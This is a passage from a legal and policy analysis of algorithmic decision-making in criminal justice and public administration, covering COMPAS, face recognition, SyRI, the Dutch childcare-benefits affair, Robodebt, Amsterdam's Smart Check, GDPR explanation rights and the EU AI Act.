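The second basis is equal protection, which forbids the government from discriminating on purpose. A defendant who shows only that a tool has worse effects on Black people will lose, because the Supreme Court requires proof of a discriminatory purpose. Secret code makes that proof almost impossible. Garrett and Rudin argue that the government has no compelling reason to hide possible discrimination if black boxes are no more accurate. But reading the code may not help the defendant much. The short rule list for rearrest makes more false predictions for Black defendants, yet a lawyer reading it would find no discriminatory purpose.

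The rules on expert evidence are probably the most promising basis. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision, whoever calls an expert must show that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the facts. A program that does well on average may still fail on an unusual sample, and it is hard to show that the program worked properly in a particular case if nobody can follow what it did.

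These rules apply mainly at trial and not at sentencing, which is why the Wisconsin court did not consider whether COMPAS would have passed the *Daubert* test. Due process protections are also weaker during investigations and bail hearings. Garrett and Rudin still want glass-box models at these stages, arguing that the government has so little reason to use anything else. That argument depends heavily on the claim that glass-box models are just as accurate, which is well supported for risk scores but much less so for images.

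### Trade secrets, testing and faces

Vendors object that disclosure would destroy the value of their products. In *Pickett*, the New Jersey court responded with a protective order, which lets defence experts examine the code without passing it on to competitors. This resolves much of the objection to disclosure, but vendors can still object to using a glass box, since a formula that fits on a worksheet is hard to sell even if a court keeps it confidential. Garrett and Rudin reply that a product may not be worth paying for once people see how it works. Even if secrecy does encourage some useful inventions, it is hard to see why a defendant should have to give up a way to show that the evidence is wrong.

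A protective order also helps only defendants who can pay an expert to read the code, whereas a lawyer can check a one-page worksheet without an expert's help. Garrett and Rudin note that courts sometimes refuse to fund experts for poor defendants.

A stronger objection is that courts need to know whether a program works, and can find out by testing it on samples with known answers. The *Wakefield* court took roughly this view. Such tests are essential for readable and secret models alike, because a readable model can still predict badly. But they can miss coding errors, especially if the vendor chooses the samples. Mistakes can also last a long time when outsiders can't check the work. The FBI made simple mathematical errors in the statistics for its DNA database, and laboratories used the faulty calculations for more than 15 years. According to Garrett and Rudin, lawyers and researchers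 could not detect the errors because the FBI had not published the statistics.

Testing must also cover the people the authority uses the tool on. When the Wisconsin court approved COMPAS, the state had been using it for four years without completing its own study, and the evidence from other states was mixed. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A later California study found that the score for general reoffending met the conventional standard, but the score for violence did not.

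Face recognition is the hardest case for a right to a glass box, because Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks work best on images. In response, they point to the interpretable bird-classifying networks described earlier. But identifying a bird's species is a different task from picking one person out of millions of driving-licence photographs, and the bird studies don't show that an interpretable network could do this as well as a black box.

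Face-recognition software still needs close scrutiny. In 2019 NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that some misidentified Black faces up to 100 times as often as white ones. Police usually treat a match as a lead and don't present it at trial, so no judge examines whether the software is reliable. In *People v. Reyes*, a New York case, the software produced one possible match for a man filmed stealing packages. A detective compared the pictures and decided they showed the same person, and the prosecution did not try to introduce the software's match as evidence.

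In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court held that the defence was entitled to learn which face recognition program the police had used, how it worked and which database it had searched. The court saw that a bad lead can spoil other evidence. If police build a photo line-up around a false match, the witness can't pick the real culprit, because his picture isn't there. Error rates and a list of the other candidates the software returned would help a defence lawyer, even if nobody could explain the match itself. For face recognition, disclosure, independent testing and a rule that police need separate evidence before they arrest anyone seem more realistic demands than an interpretable model.

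### Public control of sentencing

These objections all concern accuracy in some way. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending perfectly, there would still be a reason to keep sentencing under *meaningful public control*, so that the public, through its legislature and courts, can know and change what counts towards a sentence.

Bradley lists four purposes of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from others. A risk score is relevant to only some of them, and data cannot determine how important each one should be. Even if a perfect algorithm predicted that Mr B would be caught shoplifting next year, someone would still have to decide whether that is a reason to imprison him now. His youth makes him more likely to reoffend, but it may also make him less to blame, as judges in Virginia seem to have thought.

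The designer of a risk score decides whether to predict any arrest or only violent crime, which people to compare the defendant with, and where "high risk" begins. If a company makes these decisions in secret, it sets part of a state's penal policy without voters knowing what that policy is.

When the Wisconsin court ruled, Kentucky required its judges to consider risk assessments, and Ohio required its corrections department to choose a single validated tool. Defenders of risk scores can cite such laws as evidence that elected legislatures have approved them, but a legislature that votes for "a validated tool" has approved the use of a score without deciding what should go into it. Defenders can also fairly argue that judges have wide discretion that voters barely control, although an appeal court can review a judge's stated reasons.

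Publishing the formula would not give a legislature enough control over a risk score if the company could change the formula at will. A legislature could gain some control over even an opaque score by setting in law what it predicts, where its thresholds lie and which decisions it may influence. The Wisconsin court has already set some limits of this kind. But legislators would struggle to debate how much a defendant's youth should affect the score without knowing its current effect.

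### New rules on evidence and prediction

The main American attempt to write a rule for software evidence has stalled. Parties can avoid the reliability requirements of Rule 702 by presenting a program's output without an expert witness. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* explains that the proposed Rule 707 would require judges to apply those requirements to such output, except when it came from basic scientific instruments.

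The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and received more than 70 written comments. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence" was so vague that it could cover a computer printout, and argued separately that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence. In May 2026 the evidence rules committee decided not to advance the proposal. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In June the committee above it sent the rule back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the next step is a small conference with technical experts and lawyers on 15 October 2026.

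Even if it had passed, Rule 707 would have changed little in the cases above. It would not have applied to COMPAS at sentencing or to a face match that police used only as a lead. Experts usually present DNA results, so Rule 702 already covers them. The proposal also would have required software evidence to be reliable but not interpretable. As of 2024, Garrett and Rudin had found no American law that required glass-box AI in criminal cases, though some states had passed narrower rules on face recognition, including checks for discriminatory effects.

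Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, where that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

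The scope of the ban depends largely on the word "solely". The ban would apply if police picked out Mr B because software had flagged his age, address and debts, but not if they already had a witness who saw him at the scene and used software to help assess that evidence. An authority might try to avoid the ban by adding a hasty human review to a profile, so courts will have to decide how much the human assessment must contribute.

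The ban applies whether or not people can read the model. The first line of the short rule list for rearrest is easy to understand, but it predicts an arrest for any man aged 18 to 20 based solely on his age and sex.

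## Algorithms in public administration

Unlike the decisions of a criminal court, most decisions by a welfare office never come before a judge. But administrative law, the rules that bind public authorities, gives a welfare office less freedom than a private company has. Much of premise (1) is therefore already a legal duty for public bodies, and courts and inquiries have examined several governments' algorithms in light of that duty.

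### Why public bodies have stricter duties

The benefits office has power over Ms A only because a law grants it, so it must stay within that law. A shop can turn away a customer for almost any reason other than discrimination, but the customer can go to another shop, while Ms A can't get her benefit anywhere else. The office usually has to give reasons when it decides against her, and a court can overturn the decision. The reasons help her judge whether a challenge is worthwhile and give the court something to check.

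An authority that doesn't understand its own software will struggle to meet these duties. The advisory division of the Dutch Council of State made this point in an opinion that The Hague District Court (2020) quoted in a fraud detection case. A program may predict court rulings fairly accurately without considering the merits of any case, so its prediction can't replace legal reasoning. The division concluded that an authority cannot properly justify its actions if it bases them even partly on a self-learning system whose conclusions its staff don't understand. Busuioc recommends that public bodies prefer interpretable models so they can answer to courts, parliamentary committees, ombudsmen and auditors.

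The duty to give reasons generally applies to decisions, which leaves a gap before a decision is made. The office could say that opening an investigation is not a decision about Ms A's benefit, so it owes her no reasons yet.

### A risk model the court could not see

The Hague case concerned SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or system risk indication), which the Dutch government used to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Public bodies could combine 17 categories of data about people. A processor replaced names with codes and ran the linked files through a risk model. Analysts at a government inspectorate then checked the hits and submitted a risk report on anyone who seemed worth investigating. Other bodies could use the report for up to 20 months, and nobody had to tell the person that it existed.

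The government told the court that the model gave points for each risk indicator, with more points for less common ones, and ignored anyone whose total was below a cut-off. The government called this a "simple decision tree". If this description was accurate, the model worked much like the benefits office's four-line table. But the government refused to reveal the indicators, because people might change their behaviour to avoid them, and the court found that it could not check the description.

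The court agreed that fraud was a serious problem and that the state should use new technology against it, and it assumed that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time. It still ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. In the court's view, a risk report significantly affected a person even if no penalty followed, and people could hardly defend themselves against a report when they could not find out how the model worked. The court also could not rule out that the model treated poverty or an immigrant background as a sign of fraud. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that brought the case.

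The ruling helps close the gap in Ms A's case, because the court treated being singled out for suspicion as a serious matter in itself. It gives less support to the argument for interpretable models. If the government described SyRI correctly, the model was already simple, and making it simpler would have achieved nothing while it stayed secret. The court did not rule out all secrecy either, saying that other legal safeguards might have made up for the lack of insight into the model. One such safeguard might be confidential review by an independent body, which would also address the government's worry about cheating.

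A power to correct the reports would have been of little use to people who did not know about them. Even if the government had published the model and written to everyone it flagged, the court would still have objected that the law let the authorities combine so many kinds of data that it was hard to imagine any it left out, and that no independent body had to review a project before it started.

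### The childcare-benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration also pays childcare benefits. About 583,000 households were receiving them when the country's data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the scheme. A risk model selected new applications and changes to existing ones for officials to check by hand. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory, and the junior finance minister accepted its conclusions (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number. People who immigrate as adults get this number later in life, so its age can be a proxy for migration.

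The worst harm came after the selection, when officials took an all-or-nothing approach to repayment. A parent who received €10,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €200 of her own share of the costs might have to repay the full amount. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. In December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry report *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice") found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

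Over six years, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Some families fell into poverty, and the cabinet resigned in 2021.

Anyone who could read the risk model would have seen the nationality indicator immediately, and might have worked out what the age of the service number stood for. Removing both would have made the selection fairer, but a parent could still have had to repay €10,000 over a missing €200. A truthful explanation of the selection would not have reduced the debt either. Parents could appeal, but for years the judges upheld the repayment rule that was ruining them.

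Parents could also come under suspicion without the model, because officials investigated whole childminding agencies and treated the parents who used them as suspects. Discrimination is deeply rooted in Dutch public services in general, according to the Staatscommissie's *Voortgangsrapportage* (2025). A better algorithm would therefore have left much of this suspicion and discrimination in place. The state commission, which published the work as a progress report, is testing a method for public bodies to find risks of discrimination in their own work.

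### Robodebt, a rule anyone could read

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, used no machine learning. Software compared the income that people on benefits had reported every two weeks with their annual income in the tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person did not supply payslips or other evidence, the software assumed that

income in each fortnight = annual income / 26.

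The law, however, based the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. Mr C, an invented claimant, earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. He then loses his job and correctly claims $600 for each of the remaining 13 fortnights. His annual income is $26,000, so the software assumes that he earned $1,000 in every fortnight, including those when he had no work. By its calculation he was entitled to only

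600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $175

a fortnight. It therefore demands that he repay 13 × $425 = $5,525, although he owes nothing.

In *Amato v Commonwealth* (2019), the Australian government conceded that such an average could not establish a debt on its own. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* (2021), it recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed more than 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. A Royal Commission, the country's highest form of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned about the problem in 2014.

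Robodebt easily passes the test of simulatability, since Mr C can repeat the calculation on paper. This helped critics, who could show exactly why the formula was wrong without access to the software. But a clear explanation did not help people who no longer had payslips from years before, because the government required them to prove that they owed nothing.

Correcting individual cases did not stop the scheme either. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, set aside debts that rested on averaging. The government neither appealed against his decisions nor changed the rule, so the software kept sending demands to everyone else. The government could have switched the scheme off at any time, but it did not act until it was taken to court. Interpretability, explanations and control all depend on an authority that is willing to act on what it learns.

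### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures when it began developing Smart Check in 2019. The program screened welfare applications for possible significant errors. The city chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, the additive model that did about as well as the black boxes on the Broward County data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of an independent audit. The model used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, but not gender, nationality, age or postcode. It flagged anyone with a score above 0.56.

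According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application really needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third made the final decision. The city also consulted the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and their representatives. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop, arguing that using so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued, but removed some of the inputs the council had criticised, such as year of birth.

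The city tested the original model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives the following figures for that model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
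| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Most of these measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants, but flagged Dutch applicants were more likely to have been flagged wrongly. The figures imply that officials considered about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch applicants. The measures conflict because an imperfect model can't be equally fair on all of them when those rates differ. The city also admitted that its officials' labels were open to subjective interpretation, so part of the difference in rates may reflect their bias.

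The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers without the model instead wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often.

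To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to Western applicants who had needed investigating and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else. After retraining, the difference by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked at, grew.

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22 per cent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city's own evaluation, as summarised by openresearch.amsterdam, was more favourable. It found that the model appeared to work better than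 the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but its analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The pilot was so small that it is reasonable to call its results inconclusive. If it covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the difference would be about 22 per cent, but chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in six. The real numbers may differ from these, and chance may not explain all the reversals. The excess of investigations probably has a simpler cause, a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had been labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

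In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers' process, which the city had found to be biased in its own analysis.

The readable model made the project unusually open to criticism. The Participation Council could object to a particular input, and journalists could score an invented applicant. But as with the short rule list for rearrest, finding out which groups the model wrongly flagged more often required comparing outcomes for each group. The correction worked on old applications but failed on new ones, which is a reason for caution about premise (4). Even with a readable model, developers can predict the effect of editing a curve by hand better than the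 effect of reweighting the training data and retraining.

The power to stop the system worked, and using it spared applicants a longer experiment. The council's main objection was about whether the city should profile welfare applicants at all, and no change to the model could have resolved that.

### The French and Italian tests

In 2018 the French Constitutional Council reviewed a law that allows authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. The law's opponents argued that an authority using a self-learning algorithm would no longer know which rules it was applying. In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the law but interpreted it strictly:

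- The algorithm must follow rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance, and it may apply only existing law.
- The authority must state that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe its main features. If it can't do this without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone.
- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which then has to decide without relying only on the algorithm. A court can also demand the algorithm's characteristics.
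- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

The Council then required the authority to have *mastery* of the algorithm and of any changes to it, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the algorithm was applied in their case. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

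This test catches failures that a requirement to explain would miss. The Robodebt formula is easy to explain, but it would fail because it did not apply the law in force. The benefits office's four-line table would pass if a regulation contained it. It is less clear whether a neural network would pass. If the office trains it once and checks every later version, the network does not revise its own rules. But the office must still explain in detail how the network treated Ms A, and a list of SHAP values probably doesn't do that, though her two checked counterfactuals come closer.

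The French test's main weakness is that it covers only decisions made entirely by algorithm. The national family-benefits agency, CNAF, uses a score to choose whom to check, but officials handle the cases after that, so the test does not apply. CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited this model for bias, and campaigners are now challenging the model in court. Ms A's score of 70 would also fall outside the test if a caseworker opened the investigation.

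Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to schools across the country, and some teachers ended up far from home for reasons nobody could give them. In judgment 2270 of 2019, the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, held that an algorithm used by an authority must be *knowable*. People must be able to find out who made it and how, how it reaches decisions, what priorities it follows and which data it uses. The authority must explain the technical rule in terms that citizens and judges can understand, and judges must be able to review it fully.

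In judgment 8472, later the same year, the court added that a person must be able to check, confirm or reject the algorithm's result, and that the authority must prevent discrimination. It also held that vendors could not rely on confidentiality to keep the algorithm secret. The Italian principles therefore require human involvement in the decision, while the French test accepts a wholly automated decision if a person reconsiders it on appeal. The French test covers algorithms that change in more detail. Neither approach would have been enough in the childcare-benefits affair, where officials made the decisions and judges reviewed and approved them.

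### Programs that read what people write

Newer systems process text, which makes it harder to know what they have relied on. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using an AI tool to review foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups. Pamuk reports in *Beyond Transparency* that about 1,400 visa revocations followed in the first month and a half. The students did not see the evidence against them, and the government did not explain the tool's role. If the tool had confused a student with someone else or taken a joke literally, the student would not have known which error to dispute.

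Pamuk argues that counterfactual explanations are the wrong remedy for this kind of power. They show people how to satisfy the system but not whether its standards are right. In her example, software shows parents what they must change to keep their child, perhaps even where they live. The parents would feel bound to obey, so the explanation would increase the state's control over their lives. She would rather have authorities justify the whole system to the public by standards that people have set through politics.

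This objection is strong when a counterfactual amounts to advice on how to live, but weaker when it shows people which record is wrong. Ms A can correct her address without changing anything about her life, and she would not learn from a public justification of the scoring system that the address was the problem.

Officials have also begun to use language models to help with individual claims. In a pilot that Britain's Home Office evaluated in 2025, a model summarised asylum interviews for caseworkers, who still made the decisions. The summaries saved about 23 minutes per case, but 9 per cent were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed these from the pilot.

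Omissions from a transcript summary are easy to miss in normal use. If a summary leaves out the one sentence where an applicant describes a threat, the caseworker may write a clear and sincere refusal that never mentions the threat. The applicant then receives the caseworker's actual reasons but still can't tell what went wrong. References to the transcript help caseworkers check what is in the summary, but they would have to read the transcript itself to find what is missing.

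### The case for using algorithms

Public bodies have good reasons to use software. Amsterdam had around 35,000 welfare recipients at the end of 2024, and until 2007 it visited the home of every applicant. More than half of its investigations into applications find nothing wrong, so a tool that was better at choosing which applications to investigate would spare many people an investigation that can involve bank statements, interviews and unannounced visits. Software also applies the same rule to everyone, whereas two caseworkers may treat identical files differently. But it repeats mistakes just as consistently, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

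Officials who work without software can also be biased, so they are not a neutral standard for judging it. Amsterdam discovered its caseworkers' bias only because it tested them alongside the model, which authorities rarely do. Jiahao Chen, a consultant who audits such systems, sees this as a double standard. Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

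How much harm a mistake does also depends on what the software is for. *Support income settlement assistance (OIB)*, an entry in Amsterdam's Algorithm Register, describes a tool that fetches recipients' income data automatically, because paper declarations led to errors and caused stress. Since July 2025, another tool in the register, the *Discharge advice tool*, has selected requests that qualify for relief from municipal taxes, and an official makes the final decision. If the tool overlooks someone, the official can still grant the relief. Hans de Zwart, a critic of Smart Check who advised the city, suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. A mistake by such a program would usually mean that someone gets an unnecessary letter, whereas a mistake like the one in Ms A's file can delay the money she lives on.

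A right of appeal may not persuade people who depend on benefits to trust AI. In a study described in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, the prospect of such a right raised recipients' trust only slightly and did not overcome their basic opposition to AI. Their attitude seems reasonable after Robodebt and the childcare-benefits affair, since people could already appeal in both cases.

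## Legislation on automated decisions

The Dutch, French, Italian and Australian authorities in these cases were subject to general principles of public law. Newer laws deal with automated decisions directly, and most also cover private companies. Such a law can require a readable model, an explanation, human review or a power to change the result, and may require one without the others.

### When a score counts as a decision

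The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed the use of personal data since 2018. It does not cover police and prosecutors' work on crime, which has its own EU directive. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it.

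The safeguards depend on the exception. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A benefits office would normally rely on a law, so Ms A's right to a human reviewer would depend on whether her national parliament had included it in that law.

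An office might try to avoid making a decision "solely" by automated means by having a caseworker sign every result. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when they decide on loans. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions* that producing a credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to start, carry out or end a contract with the person. A Dutch government letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, adds that this holds even if a person takes the final decision. Without such a rule, the bank could say that it doesn't know how the score was produced, and the agency could say that it only supplied a number.

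If Ms A's caseworker opens an investigation for every score of 40 or more without looking further, her score of 70 is probably the real decision. But SCHUFA concerned private contracts, and a court would have to agree that an investigation affects her about as seriously as a refused loan affects a borrower. It would also have to decide how much reliance on a score counts as "strong". An article on the legal site Mondaq suggests that a reviewer who never departs from the system's recommendations may look like a rubber stamp. A low override rate is a reasonable warning sign, but it doesn't prove that the review is a formality.

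### What the explanation must contain

Article 15(1)(h) lets people subject to a fully automated decision ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this gave them a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, an introductory passage that creates no duties by itself. The CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that Article 15(1)(h) does give them that right.

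A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked for the logic, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Despite the refusal, the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

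The CJEU ruled that the agency must explain, concisely and in a form CK can understand, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, even if its system is complex. She must be able to tell which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

The words "actually applied" bring the ruling close to premise (1). They seem to rule out giving a sound reason that played no part in the score, which ISO/IEC would call a justification. But they do not require a readable model, and one would not always be enough. The benefits office could print its four-line table in a letter to Ms A, but a lender with hundreds of readable rules would still have to pick out and explain the ones that decided the case.

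The ruling also gives some support to post-hoc explanations. The CJEU wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, the kind of explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. The ruling leaves this to national judges and does not specify how many counterfactuals a person should get or who chooses them. The benefits office could therefore leave out the one that points to Ms A's address record.

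Other provisions of the GDPR partly fill this gap. Article 15 also entitles her to see the data itself, and Article 16 to have mistakes corrected, so she could find the false address in her file and dispute it. Together, the data and the counterfactuals would give her most of what she needs.

A list of SHAP values or a LIME explanation is harder to assess, and the CJEU mentioned neither method. Either could show CK which data mattered. But the agency chooses the baseline for SHAP or the neighbourhood for LIME, so a judge may doubt that the resulting numbers describe a principle the system applied.

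A company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must disclose the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that a member state may not fix the result in advance. CK therefore has no automatic right to the list of scores that the expert wanted, but a judge can look at protected material on her behalf.

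Her case concerned a refused €10 contract. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, but in February 2025 she was still in court trying to enforce the right.

### The Dutch draft on explanations

The Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has gone further than the CJEU. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes the authority's 31-page draft guidance, which was open for comment until 26 May 2026. Organisations would have to give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision. Anyone who asked would also get a specific explanation, in principle within a month. It would cover the data used as factors, their weights, the intermediate steps, and how the data led to the result.

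The draft sorts models by how easily an organisation can explain them. Small decision trees, short rule lists and small regression models, such as a formula that prices a house in Groningen at €100,000 plus €5,000 per square metre, are "insightful". Larger models may need additional techniques such as SHAP, LIME or counterfactuals. The authority cites an interdisciplinary study and warns that none of these techniques yet explains a decision completely enough for a person to check it, so organisations may have to add other information. For the most opaque models, it knows of no technique that explains enough.

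Before using a model, an organisation would have to find out whether it could meet its duty to explain. For fully automated decisions, this comes close to requiring a readable model, or at least one that existing techniques can make sufficiently clear. The draft also rejects a language model's explanations of itself. If someone asks a model for the square root of 9, it may answer 3 and add that 3 times 3 is 9. That explains why the answer is correct but not how the model reached it, and it would be true even if the model had copied the 3 from somewhere.

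Explanations can have consequences beyond one case. The draft mentions a man in Finland who asked why a lender had automatically refused him a loan. He learned that he would have got it if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language. His case set off a wider debate about discrimination by algorithms. The counterfactual revealed the problem because it included changes to his sex and first language, not only to things he could control.

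The draft's model letter is less convincing. It replaces a sentence full of technical codes with a plain statement that the lender rejected the application and that the amount requested influenced the decision most. Anyone can understand this, but it may leave out part of the reason, like the letter that names only Ms A's change of address. The applicant also can't tell from it whether asking for a smaller loan would help.

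Mondaq's article calls the Dutch draft one of the strictest positions so far, because the draft suggests that fully automated decisions by an opaque language model may be practically impossible to make lawfully. The article adds that the laws generally do not require perfect explainability, and that a company can explain the data it used, its policies, the model version, how it tested the model, and what human review it offers. Ms A could receive all of this about the network and still not know why she scored 70, so this information would probably fall short of what the CJEU requires. The Dutch draft may require more than the CJEU does, because a judge could accept one good counterfactual without any weights or intermediate steps. Guidance from a regulator does not bind the courts, and this guidance was only a draft.

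### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) summarises the case in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

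The Dutch data-protection authority's central finding against Uber was a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French data-protection authority. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. Uber has stopped the violations, according to the EDPB, but has appealed. An Uber spokesperson quoted in Reuters' *Netherlands* (2026) said the company's policies include human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute decisions. The courts may therefore have to decide what Uber's reviewers actually did.

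The main violation was that the drivers had no one who could look at their ratings and reopen their accounts, which is the problem premise (3) describes. An explanation such as "We closed your account because your ratings were too low" would not have fixed this, even though it is easy to understand and may have been true.

Employing human reviewers may not be enough either. In an earlier case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human reviews were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced practical guidance on making human intervention meaningful.

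The fine was almost 2 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about half of the legal maximum, but there is much less enforcement in other industries. In October 2026 the authority reported on 29 Dutch debt collectors that use algorithms and AI to estimate whether people will pay. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that some of the collectors' decisions were fully automated and that the authority thinks unlawful automation is probably already widespread in the industry. The collectors' trade association said it could not yet judge whether the sample was typical of its members. In a Dutch survey of 1,480 residents, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention.

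Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. The Dutch government warned that some of the amendments threatened core principles of data protection, and the proposal was still contested in negotiations in April 2026. Lawyers who wrote about the Uber fine in November 2025 still described Article 22 with its original exceptions.

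### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which also contains the ban on predicting crime solely by profiling, has its main rules for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. They include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, assessing credit, hiring, and some work by police and courts. Four articles are relevant to explanation and control:

- Under Article 13, the system's provider must make it transparent enough for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it properly. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits.
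- Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it.
- Under Article 26, the deployer must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- Under Article 86, a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful.

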